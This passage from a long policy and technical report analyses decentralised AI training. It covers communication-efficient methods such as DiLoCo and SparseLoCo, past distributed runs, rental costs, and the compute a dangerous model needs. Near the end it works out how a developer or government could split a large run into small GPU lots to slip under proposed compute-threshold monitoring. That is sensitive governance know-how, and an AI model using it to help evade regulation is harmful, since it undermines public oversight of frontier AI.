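Each exchange is as large as in ordinary training but happens once every H steps instead of at every step. In Epoch AI's example of training DeepSeek-V3 over home connections, each of the 235,000 updates would take about 8 days to transmit. With H = 500, there would be 470 exchanges, so transmission would take just over ten years instead of 5,000.

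Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight replicas and H = 500. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, where lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Ordinary training with the same data, computation and number of successive steps reached 15.30. Ordinary training that used the same computation for eight times as many successive steps reached 14.72, but would have taken eight times as long. Raising H from 50 to 1,000, which makes data exchanges less frequent, increased DiLoCo's perplexity by only 2.9%.

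These experiments were small even for 2023. The largest model had 400 million parameters. Most runs began with a model already trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way, but starting from scratch made little difference.

### Sending the model in pieces

The original DiLoCo sends the whole model in one burst, and the chips sit idle until the exchange is complete. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, removed most of the burst and idle time.

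One method divides the model into fragments of three layers and exchanges each fragment on its own schedule. With two fragments and 100 steps between exchanges of each (H = 100), the replicas exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. The total traffic is the same as if they exchanged the whole model every 100 steps, but the peak is lower. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so its peak traffic falls by a factor of eight.

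The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the shared version arrives, the local version has changed, so each replica blends the two:

θ_fragment = α θ_local + (1 − α) θ_shared

With α = 0.5, the replica gives both versions equal weight. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss (the model's error in predicting text) by less than 0.2%. Training also tolerated two replicas receiving their updates a few steps apart, which would help if the sites had different chips.

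The last change is to send each number in 4 bits instead of 32, with one bit for the sign and three for the size. The researchers found no evidence that this made the model worse.

They then trained a billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. The loss was 2.45, the same as with ordinary training, although the replicas exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. The new method did slightly better on two standard tests and about two percentage points worse on a third.

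In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps) was enough to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary training needed 100 to 300 Gbps. Larger models don't need proportionally faster links, because each training step takes longer and leaves more time for the transfer. Although 1 Gbps is slow for a data centre, it is about 17 times the typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps).

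The main experiments used only two replicas. Douillard and colleagues wrote that the most needed research was on how to add replicas efficiently without using more training text.

### Sending only the largest changes

SparseLoCo, the method behind *Covenant-72B*, compresses the differences much further. It divides each table of parameters into blocks of 64 by 64, or 4,096 values, and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each replica keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to the next round's difference:

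sent = Q(Top-k(β e_old + Δ))

e_new = β e_old + Δ − sent

Here e is the unsent remainder, Top-k selects the 64 largest values, and Q rounds each to 2 bits. The factor β, set to 0.95, makes old remainders fade slowly. A parameter that moves slightly in the same direction every round eventually builds up enough change to be among the 64. Keeping the remainder is probably essential. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, setting some values to zero made the model noticeably worse, but rounding all of them to 4 bits did not.

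The receiver also has to know where each value belongs. Twelve bits can label 4,096 positions, so the cost is:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits per block

896 / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

That is about 146 times less than sending every value at 32 bits. Positions make up most of the remaining traffic. An ideal encoding would need only 7.4 bits per position, but the developers found that getting close to this limit added too much overhead.

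For a model with 72 billion parameters and an upload speed of 100 Mbps, one update has the following size and upload time:

| Format | Bits per parameter | Size of update | Upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 32 | 288 GB | 6.4 hours |
| 8-bit, as in INTELLECT-1 | 8 | 72 GB | 1.6 hours |
| 4-bit, as in Streaming DiLoCo | 4 | 36 GB | 48 minutes |
| SparseLoCo | 0.22 | 2 GB | 2.6 minutes |

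In the *Covenant-72B* run, each participant trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, between exchanges. Everything else in a round took an average of 70 seconds, according to the report, so the GPUs were training about 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, with exchanges of about 8 minutes after every 38 minutes of training.

The 70-second figure is hard to reconcile with the report's connection speeds of at most 110 Mbps up and 500 Mbps down. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB takes 143 seconds. Each participant also downloads everyone else's update, which with 20 participants is about 37 GB and takes about ten minutes. The timing would make more sense if the speeds were actually in megabytes per second, or roughly 0.9 Gbps up and 4 Gbps down. Unless much of the transfer took place during training, the run is weaker evidence about ordinary home connections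 than the stated speeds suggest.

The downloads also grow with the number of participants. With 1,000 of them, each would have to download almost 2 terabytes per round, which takes nearly nine hours at 500 Mbps. A central server could add up the updates and send out only the total. Because participants select different positions, the total of 1,000 updates would change nearly every parameter, but at 4 bits per parameter it would be only 36 GB, which takes about ten minutes to download. That would make the traffic manageable, but training would then depend on the kind of central point that decentralised projects are trying to eliminate.

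### Carrying on when machines fail

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo still require the replicas to advance together, so one slow or broken group can delay the rest. Machines with many owners are likely to drop out more often than those in a single data centre. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, April 2026) removes the need for replicas to advance together.

Each group of chips, which the paper calls a learner, trains at its own speed and regularly tells a central program how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed. When a fragment is due for an exchange, the program waits only until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported. If the network has time to spare, the program waits a little longer so that it can include more of them. It then combines their versions with weights that favour learners that have processed more text:

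weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

A learner that has broken down misses the exchange, but picks up the latest fragments when it returns.

The team simulated training on up to 2.4 million chips, assuming that each chip fails about once a year. At that size, a chip fails every 13 seconds. With all the chips in one learner, only 40% of their time was spent on useful work, even though the system could continue on the chips still running. With sixteen learners, the figure was 86%, because each failure interrupted only a sixteenth of the system. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 88% with one learner and 99% with sixteen.

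These results mainly concern very large companies. In the largest simulation, each of the sixteen learners had 150,000 chips, far more than any small provider owns. The simulation covered chip failures but not slow links, and the team's real experiments used only thousands of chips. A quorum would also help a network of unreliable small owners, but someone would first have to show that a model still learns well with far more than sixteen learners.

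### The price of more replicas

Replicas drift apart while they train alone, and averaging cancels some of what each has learned. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the effect by training models of different sizes with one, two, four and eight replicas. They set H at 30 and used 20 tokens of text per parameter, regardless of the number of replicas. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with ordinary training:

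| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

A single replica does better than ordinary training because the outer momentum is useful even when there is nothing to average. Two replicas do no worse than ordinary training at the larger sizes. More than two do worse, but the gap shrinks as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters. The trend is less clear after that: with four replicas, the gap widened from 0.18% at 4 billion parameters to 0.29% at 10 billion. The researchers predicted the training settings for those two sizes from smaller models instead of searching for the best ones, which may explain some of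 the difference.

A small rise in loss can take a lot of compute to reverse. In these experiments, loss with one replica is roughly proportional to N^(−0.096), where N is the number of parameters. The amount of training text grows in proportion to N, so training compute grows with N². At 2.4 billion parameters, loss is about 1.5% higher with eight replicas than with one. Making up for that would require a model about 16% larger, which takes about 35% more compute to train. By the same calculation, it would take 2.3 times the compute at 35 million parameters and 1.5 times at 550 million.

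Epoch AI also reads the paper's results as showing that eight replicas need about 1.5 times as much compute as one for the same performance, and estimates that 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much as a single cluster. This amounts to assuming that every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5. Ten thousand is about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6.

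At that rate, matching a centralised run of 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days would take about 17,000 H100s instead of 2,900. The inefficiency also matters for compute thresholds, which count all the operations a developer uses. A run with 10,000 replicas that reached 10^25 FLOP would produce a model only about as good as one from a centralised run of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI calls the sixfold figure a naive extrapolation, and it could be wrong in either direction. If the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow, a frontier model might lose less. But Charles and colleagues tested at most eight replicas, and developers using many more would be limited by how finely they can divide a batch. In the paper's fitted formula, the best total batch size grows with about the 0.34 power of the number of replicas, so going from 8 replicas to 10,000 would make the best batch about 11 times larger but split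 it among 1,250 times as many replicas. A batch of 63 million tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3's training, would leave each of 10,000 replicas with only about 6,300 tokens per step. The developer would have to use a larger batch than is efficient or give each replica very little work.

The original DiLoCo experiments included one test with more than eight replicas. Each replica did the same amount of work however many there were, so adding replicas increased the total compute. Perplexity was 15.02 with 8 replicas, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64, so using eight times the compute barely reduced it. But the model was small, and even one replica processed far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter, so there may have been little room for more training to help.

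### Machines too small for the model

All these methods require each replica to hold the entire model and its training records. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a gaming card with 24 GB can hold a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and a server with eight H100s can hold one of about 40 billion. Covenant-72B's model needed about 1,150 GB, so the project expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's larger B200 chips. DiLoCo needs more memory because each replica must also store the last shared model and the outer momentum. Douillard and colleagues put the increase at 66%, but their streaming version can keep most of the extra data in a server's ordinary memory and move one fragment at a time to the GPUs.

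Owners of smaller machines have to split the model across those machines. Epoch AI describes SWARM, a 2023 method that uses pipeline parallelism over the internet, which places different layers on different nodes. No node needs enough memory for the whole model, but intermediate results and gradients have to cross the internet for every token.

By a rough calculation, gaming cards training a model like Covenant-72B over 60 Mbps uploads would be idle 97% of the time. The model would need at least 48 RTX 4090s, each holding about 1.5 billion parameters. At 40% utilisation, one card could process around 7,400 tokens a second. The model represents each token at a layer boundary by 8,192 numbers, and a node must send that many forward and the same number back. At 16 bits per number, that is about 262,000 bits per token, so the upload can carry only about 230 tokens a second.

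The mismatch shrinks as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the data sent per token but roughly quadruples the computation in each layer, so the link has more time to transfer the data. SWARM's developers call this the square-cube law.

Protocol Models, a method from Pluralis Research, also reduces the data itself. It keeps the intermediate results within a small subspace, so a much shorter list of coordinates can describe each long list of numbers. This can shrink the data up to 100-fold. In the example above, the link could then carry about 23,000 tokens a second, and the card would become the bottleneck. By December 2025 Pluralis had used the technique for an 8-billion-parameter model and had trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' machines.

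These calculations cover only bandwidth. A chain of 48 machines also needs many pieces of text in progress at once to keep every card busy, and if a machine drops out, the chain breaks unless another machine holds the same layers. Epoch AI believes that good engineering can solve the problem of unreliable machines, and cites SWARM as an example.

Splitting the model across cards would reduce the penalty for having many replicas. If 48 cards hold one copy, 10,000 cards make only about 208 replicas. By Epoch AI's rough rule, the penalty would be about 2.8 times the compute instead of 6 times. But the cards sharing a copy would have to exchange data constantly, which DiLoCo was designed to avoid. Nobody has yet combined splitting with DiLoCo near frontier scale.

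Researchers have also split models in other ways. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of the network for each token, different nodes can hold different parts. Pluralis has experimented with giving each node a different section of a long text.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning avoids many of these problems because most of the machines do not train anything. The largest decentralised example Epoch AI had found by December 2025 was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 nodes to improve QwQ-32B, a published model with 32 billion parameters.

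Most nodes only produced attempts at problems, and they could keep working with an older version of the model while a new one downloaded. An automatic check scored each attempt relative to the others in its group, and a smaller set of training nodes used the scores to update the model.

The nodes making the attempts need much less memory, because they store the parameters without the training records. For 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each, they need 64 GB, compared with about 512 GB for training. They also don't need to average anything with one another. More nodes produce more attempts, and if one disappears, the others can continue.

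Generating text also takes more GPU time than its operation count suggests, because the chip repeatedly waits for data from its own memory. INTELLECT-2's developers discarded groups in which no attempt was better than the others, since the model could learn nothing from them, and this shifted more of the work to the scattered nodes. The nodes generating attempts used four times as much compute as the training nodes, so about 80% of the compute needed no fast links between nodes.

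However, INTELLECT-2 started from a model that another developer had already pre-trained, so the run is better evidence about adapting published models than about replacing large pre-training clusters. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised cluster, which suggests that even a company committed to scattered training can find a cluster more practical.

### From two sites to thousands

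A training run split between two large sites can lose very little speed. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on about 3,000 GPUs split between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Training ran at more than 96% of the speed the same number of GPUs reached at one site.

Distance is one of the easier obstacles. Suppose a developer trains a 32-billion-parameter model at two sites 9,000 miles apart, linked at 25 Gbps. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel that far through fibre, which hardly matters if the training method exchanges data every few minutes. The link's capacity matters much more. Sending all 32 billion parameters at full precision takes 41 seconds at 25 Gbps, but almost five hours at 60 Mbps, a typical home upload speed.

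A crowd of small machines also lacks the other advantages of two data centres. With two replicas, Charles and colleagues found no loss at all in their larger models. Each data centre can hold a complete model, so it doesn't need to pass intermediate results over the internet for every token. A developer with two sites can also arrange reliable connections and similar hardware in advance. An open network has to cope with participants who leave without warning or send false results, and a successful run at two sites doesn't test whether training can work under those conditions.

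Bandwidth may also become a problem again as models grow. Charles and colleagues simulated DiLoCo for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. With an exchange every 300 steps, DiLoCo needed 1.7 Gbps to keep the chips busy half the time, while ordinary training needed 324 Gbps. The simulation assumed clusters fast enough to finish each step in 20 seconds. Slower machines would need less bandwidth but take longer to finish the run. Stronger compression would also lower the bandwidth requirement.

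Epoch AI is optimistic that compression will keep up as models grow. It estimates that 4-bit numbers and moderate sparsification would have allowed INTELLECT-1's network to train a model eight times larger, which would justify about 64 times the compute. Exchanging data while training continues could double the model's size again and bring the increase in compute to about 256 times. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so such a run would use about 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold but well below California's. This estimate covers only what the connections could support. The run would also need far more computing power than INTELLECT-1's peak of 14 nodes with eight H100s each, and Epoch AI notes that many of the techniques are untested at scale or in combination.

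The existing evidence is more relevant to a developer who rents a few hundred GPUs from each of ten small clouds. Each cloud could hold a replica of even a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which needs at least 134 H100s. A commercial data centre can also usually get a connection of several gigabits per second. By Epoch AI's rule, ten replicas would need only about 1.6 times the compute of a single cluster, which a developer could accept much more easily than the sixfold increase for 10,000 separate machines.

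## Whether anyone can assemble enough scattered GPUs

Ten well-connected sites could probably train one large model with little loss of efficiency, but someone would first have to obtain the GPUs. Even in a single cluster, a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s for a hundred days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000. The largest decentralised pre-training runs so far have had the computing power of a few hundred H100s.

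### The runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Training text | FLOP | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200s |
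| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10^22 | Anyone with one suitable GPU |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.6 × 10^20 | The developer's own rented GPUs |

The developers of Pluralis-8B reported its FLOP figure. The others follow from the 6ND rule.

INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100s and scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute, so scattering the work doesn't seem to have reduced quality much. The version of Consilience in the table scored 24.2%, no better than guessing. Nous Research presented the run mainly as a proof of feasibility in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, then turned to training several new models in parallel. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs before 2026 used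 up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so Consilience may have used slightly more compute than Covenant-72B by the time its training stopped.

Covenant-72B was the first of these models to score well. According to Templar Research's *checkpoint one*, the run began on 12 September 2025, and its developers announced the finished model the following March. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama-2-70B and 65.5% for LLM360 K2, another model of similar size. Llama-2-70B had taken about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as Covenant-72B. But Covenant-72B's last stage of training used selected, better data, including worked instructions, so its score is weak evidence about the training method alone. The comparison models were also years old. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, called the run a meaningful win for distributed training but noted that the model it matched came out in 2023. By the end of 2025,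 the largest training runs, such as the one for Grok 4, had used about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

The network had trouble staying full. Each round could combine updates from up to 20 participants, but the average was 16.9. *Covenant-72B* reports that about 24 were active at a time, but automatic checks rejected some of their work. The developers once had to extend the training schedule because too few participants had joined. Participants earned tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for computing work, but each needed a server with eight B200 GPUs. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, says such a server rents for about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody can join on those terms.

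Pluralis-8B comes closest to the idea of a crowd of small machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was split into seven stages, so that each participant held only one and needed just a single GPU with 24 GB of memory. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, with room for about 60 at a time. They joined 669 times and left 607 times, while the network kept processing about 170,000 tokens a second. For the same rated computing power, it processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a Llama model of similar size. About two-thirds of the way through, many machines left at once, and the model recovered within a few thousand steps.

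Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, and 208 got in. The developers kept the number down partly because extra copies of a stage tend to diverge, so at this size the training method limited participation more than the supply of GPUs did.

Still, the whole pool had the rated speed of only about 40 H100s, and at the run's actual pace, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 36 years. Pluralis supplied roughly half of the pool's capacity, including every machine for the first and last stages. If all 612 applicants had joined at once with similar hardware, they would have brought a little over 200 H100-equivalents. Most of the machines were not ordinary home computers. The typical one had 504 GB of main memory and a 703 Mbps download speed, which suggests that many contributors used professional or rented servers.

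Orion-100B had the most parameters in the table and by far the least training. Cruz's team at Macrocosmos, another Bittensor developer, split the model among single A100s in five American data centres, using 48 GPUs in all. Training ran at about 65% of the speed the team expected from GPUs at one site. The team stopped after two days to save money, having used about 1/700 of Covenant-72B's compute. At the speed of that run, training the model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about seven years. The run is useful evidence that a model of that size can be split across the internet, but not that anyone can gather enough GPUs to finish training one.

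Other recent announcements have the same weakness. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model, but on only four nodes. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a model fourteen times the size of Covenant-72B on the same part of Bittensor, starting in May 2026, but the model produced there in August had 8.6 billion parameters.

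That model's developers ran a contest instead of pooling GPUs. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes how, over 70 days, each participant downloaded the current best model, trained it further on any hardware and data they liked, and submitted the result. If the new version predicted text measurably better, it became the model to beat. The eventual winner scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. Participants exchanged nothing while they trained, so slow connections hardly mattered. But each improvement was limited by one participant's resources, and only 203 of 2,163 challengers won, so most of the computation was wasted. The total amount of computation is unknown.

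### How far the trend can go

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year. The compute used in frontier training had been growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI doesn't expect the faster trend to last that long, and used two earlier networks to estimate where it might stop. One is Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, about as much as 6,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. A hundred days at that speed would give 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The other is Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. That much money would buy an AI data centre drawing about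 a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin mining is a close comparison to a training network. Folding@home's volunteers worked on separate pieces of a problem and never had to wait for one another. The $30 billion of Bitcoin hardware shows how much people will buy for a reliable reward, but those chips can only mine, so none of them could train a model. A training network would have to offer an equally trusted reward before it had a valuable model to sell.

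Epoch AI's starting point is an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second for Covenant's network, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The settings in *Covenant-72B* imply a much lower speed. Each participant processed 11.8 million tokens in a round lasting about 21 minutes. With an average of 16.9 participants, that comes to 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, more than 4,000 times slower than the data centre. Epoch AI's estimate that such networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold fits the lower speed much better, since Folding@home was about 35 times faster than 7 × 10^16.

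Epoch AI thinks future runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025 if they also train for longer, and that the rapid growth could last another three to six years. But a network growing 20-fold a year would reach a 50-fold increase in 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase in 2.8. Growth would therefore have to slow sharply by 2028 at the latest, well before the two trends could meet.

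Growth seems to have slowed already. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came about 16 months later. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, only enough to keep pace with the frontier. If Consilience did reach 6 × 10^23 FLOP, growth was faster in 2025 and then stopped, since no 2026 run with a known total was larger. Had compute grown 20-fold a year for two years after INTELLECT-1, there would now be a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest known runs are about a fortieth or a fiftieth of that.

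This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralised developers will not reach the frontier this decade. However, the frontier's growth rate is less certain than it looks, because companies have published little about the compute behind their recent models. The decentralised trend is also based on a few start-ups with small budgets. At the price Cruz gives for a B200 server, renting the GPUs behind Covenant-72B would cost roughly $2 million for the 80 or so days of training that its settings imply. A company or government willing to spend a hundred times as much could exceed the trend.

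### What there is to rent

The world has far more chips than such a buyer would need. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI was using around 1.7 million, Anthropic at least a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the AI labs of Google and Meta, these five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the running chips. The 29,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP are about 0.2% of the running chips.

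Most of the other half is not fragmented capacity, though. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and Meta about a tenth. Google devotes roughly half of its share to its cloud business, and Meta uses much of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Smaller AI developers, companies that run open-weight models, and makers of image, audio and robotics software use much of the rest, often in very large data centres owned by the same few cloud companies. A customer could rent some of this capacity, but only from a firm that a regulator already watches.

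Few counts exist of the GPUs in small clouds and on peer marketplaces. According to BlockEden.xyz, Gensyn, a marketplace for AI computing, reported computing power equal to more than 5,000 H100s when it opened in April 2026. On paper, that is enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, even with some loss to slow links. But the total doesn't show how many of those GPUs were grouped together in large enough numbers to hold a big model, or how many were free. A few small clouds with a thousand GPUs each would be much more useful to a developer than the same total number of GPUs scattered singly.

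Idle GPUs have also become harder to find. In a December 2025 forecast, Epoch AI supposed that a significant fraction of the world's AI chips might sit idle for long periods. By May 2026, supply was tight and the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data centre.

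The two companies may soon leave a smaller share of the world's computing power for everyone else. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power every year, while the world's total has been tripling. If the two companies together started with a fifth of the total and kept growing at OpenAI's rate, they would have about 40% in two and a half years and 80% in five. Everyone else's computing power would still grow, because the total is growing so fast, but more firms that the large clouds had turned away would be competing for small lots.

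### What a run would cost

Prices for large numbers of GPUs are usually private, but Cruz gives two mid-2026 prices for small rentals. A server with eight B200s rents for $50 an hour, or $6.25 per chip. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so this is about $2.75 per H100-equivalent hour. An A100 rents for as little as $1.25 an hour but has less than a third of an H100's speed, so it costs about $4 per H100-equivalent hour.

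The difference weakens one of the main economic claims for scattered training. Cruz says that a copy of Orion-100B's model ran on A100s costing $20 an hour, while each copy of Covenant-72B needed a server costing $50 an hour. The A100s make it cheaper to take part, but the $50 server does more than three times as many operations, so each operation costs less. Older chips would be cheaper per operation only at a large discount. Cruz says that GPUs which the owner can take back at short notice sometimes cost up to 90% less, and a training method that tolerates machines dropping out could use them. Tens of thousands of them are unlikely to be available at that price during a shortage.

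At $2.75, renting 29,000 H100s for a hundred days (about 70 million GPU-hours) costs around $190 million. If the GPUs come in separate lots, each lot trains its own copy of the model, and Epoch AI's rough rule multiplies the compute by 1.5 for every eightfold increase in copies. The extra compute means more lots, which raises the penalty again, so the number of lots has to be worked out by repetition. For lots of 500 H100s, it settles at about 155. The result for three sizes of run, each lasting a hundred days, is:

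| Training run | H100s in one cluster | Rent | Scattered lots for the same quality | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $1.9 million | 37 lots of 16 | $3.9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $19 million | 9 lots of 500 | $29 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $190 million | 155 lots of 500 | $510 million |

The step from nine lots to 155 matters more than the money. A small team could plausibly open accounts with nine small clouds, but in a tight market it would probably have to go to the large clouds as well to find 155 with 500 H100s free for the same hundred days. The last row also depends on a penalty that researchers have measured only up to eight copies.

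Smaller lots further increase the penalty for the largest run. With 10,000 copies it is about sixfold, so the run would need 174,000 H100s in lots of around 17 and cost $1.15 billion. A lot that size could hold a model of only about 85 billion parameters, much smaller than a developer would normally choose for so much compute. The developer could split a larger model among several lots, as Pluralis does, but the lots would then have to exchange data constantly.

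The smallest run in the table, at 10^24 FLOP, is at the training limit in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, and its lots of sixteen GPUs are the largest that the treaty would leave unmonitored. Thirty-seven such lots could complete the run in a hundred days for less than $4 million if the model fits on a single lot, which is possible for a run of this size. Over a year, about seven lots would be enough. Limiting the size of each lot therefore does little to stop such a run unless authorities can also see who controls several lots.

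These prices are probably too low for a large buyer, because they are for single machines and a large purchase would push the market up. If Anthropic's $15 billion paid only for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, twice the price used here. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of a second data centre, though Epoch AI suspects Anthropic may be paying a large premium. The table also leaves out staff, storage and failed attempts. Cruz's team ran more than 750 smaller experiments before it tried Orion-100B.

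### Who would pay

Volunteers are the least likely source of a frontier run. Folding@home reached the computing power of about 6,000 H100s, but it asked people to help with medical research, and they could take part with ordinary computers. Training a large model requires much better hardware and connections. An open project might still grow well beyond Pluralis-8B, because people kept applying to join throughout that run, but it would have to train about 130 times as fast as Pluralis-8B did to finish 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days.

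Paying in tokens attracts better machines but exposes participants to falls in the token's price. In April 2026 the company behind Covenant-72B left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network and of suspending token payments to the company's projects. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours, then recovered a little. Participants who rent servers in dollars and earn in tokens quickly lose money when the price falls like that. The network survived the loss of its best-known developer, and other people later restarted the company's projects from the published code. But a run that needs thousands of GPUs for months depends heavily on the payments continuing to cover the rent.

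A legitimate company that is short of chips can afford to assemble scattered GPUs, but it usually has better options. When Anthropic was short of computing power in 2026, it rented an entire data centre from a competitor and signed larger contracts with Amazon and Google, rather than seeking GPUs in lots of 500. Epoch AI likewise expects frontier companies to keep building efficient data centres of their own. A more realistic case is a company that the large clouds refuse to serve, such as a Chinese developer that cannot buy enough chips under American export controls. Even that company would get more out of small lots by using them for inference or reinforcement learning, where slow links matter little, and keeping its own clusters for pre-training.

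The remaining case is a developer who wants to avoid the law, and whether scattering is worth the trouble depends on what the law does. Europe's rules at 10^25 FLOP impose duties such as testing but don't forbid the model, so paying an extra $10 million to hide the run would make sense only for a developer who expected to fail the tests or meant to keep the model secret. If a treaty banned such runs, the extra cost would be small next to the advantage of having the only new model, and a government could afford even the $510 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. A government could also hide a data centre, and might find that easier than managing 155 landlords. A well-funded start-up or a criminal organisation could handle nine contracts and raise about $30 million, but it would also have to find people who know how to train a model of that size.

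## How much training compute a dangerous model needs

If 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous model, a team that can rent 3,000 scattered H100s but not 30,000 can still train one. Nobody has measured how much compute a dangerous model needs, and the amount falls as researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

### Two effects of better methods

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out what happens as training gets cheaper. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that labelled photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Part of such savings comes from cheaper hardware and part from better algorithms. In symbols, an investment of i dollars gives performance

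p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h is the number of operations the money buys, and f_a is the performance developers can get from that many operations. Both improve over time.

The paper's "access effect" is that a fixed level of performance costs less every year, so more people can reach it. Its "performance effect" is that the same money buys a better model every year, for rich and poor developers alike. Suppose one developer uses 10^26 FLOP per model and another uses 10^24. If methods become six times as efficient, they can match models that used to take 6 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively. The smaller developer is now closer to last year's frontier but still a factor of 100 behind this year's. Someone who needs a model with one particular harmful skill therefore only has to wait until they can afford it, but having the best model requires keeping up with the leaders' spending.

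The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by improving them further. But leading companies have raised their spending faster than everyone else and become secretive. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. This secrecy means outsiders get new methods late, through leaks, independent discovery or employees who change jobs.

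Some dangerous tools may not need a large training run. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they make an exception for specialised biological models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, which one H100 could do in three days at 40% utilisation. A similar tool could help somebody design a weapon, and every compute threshold in force or under discussion is far above 10^20 FLOP.

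### How fast the requirement falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Measuring this is difficult because a single benchmark soon becomes too easy. The team therefore placed 179 models on one scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then related each model's position on the scale, C, to its training compute, F:

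C = k ln F + b

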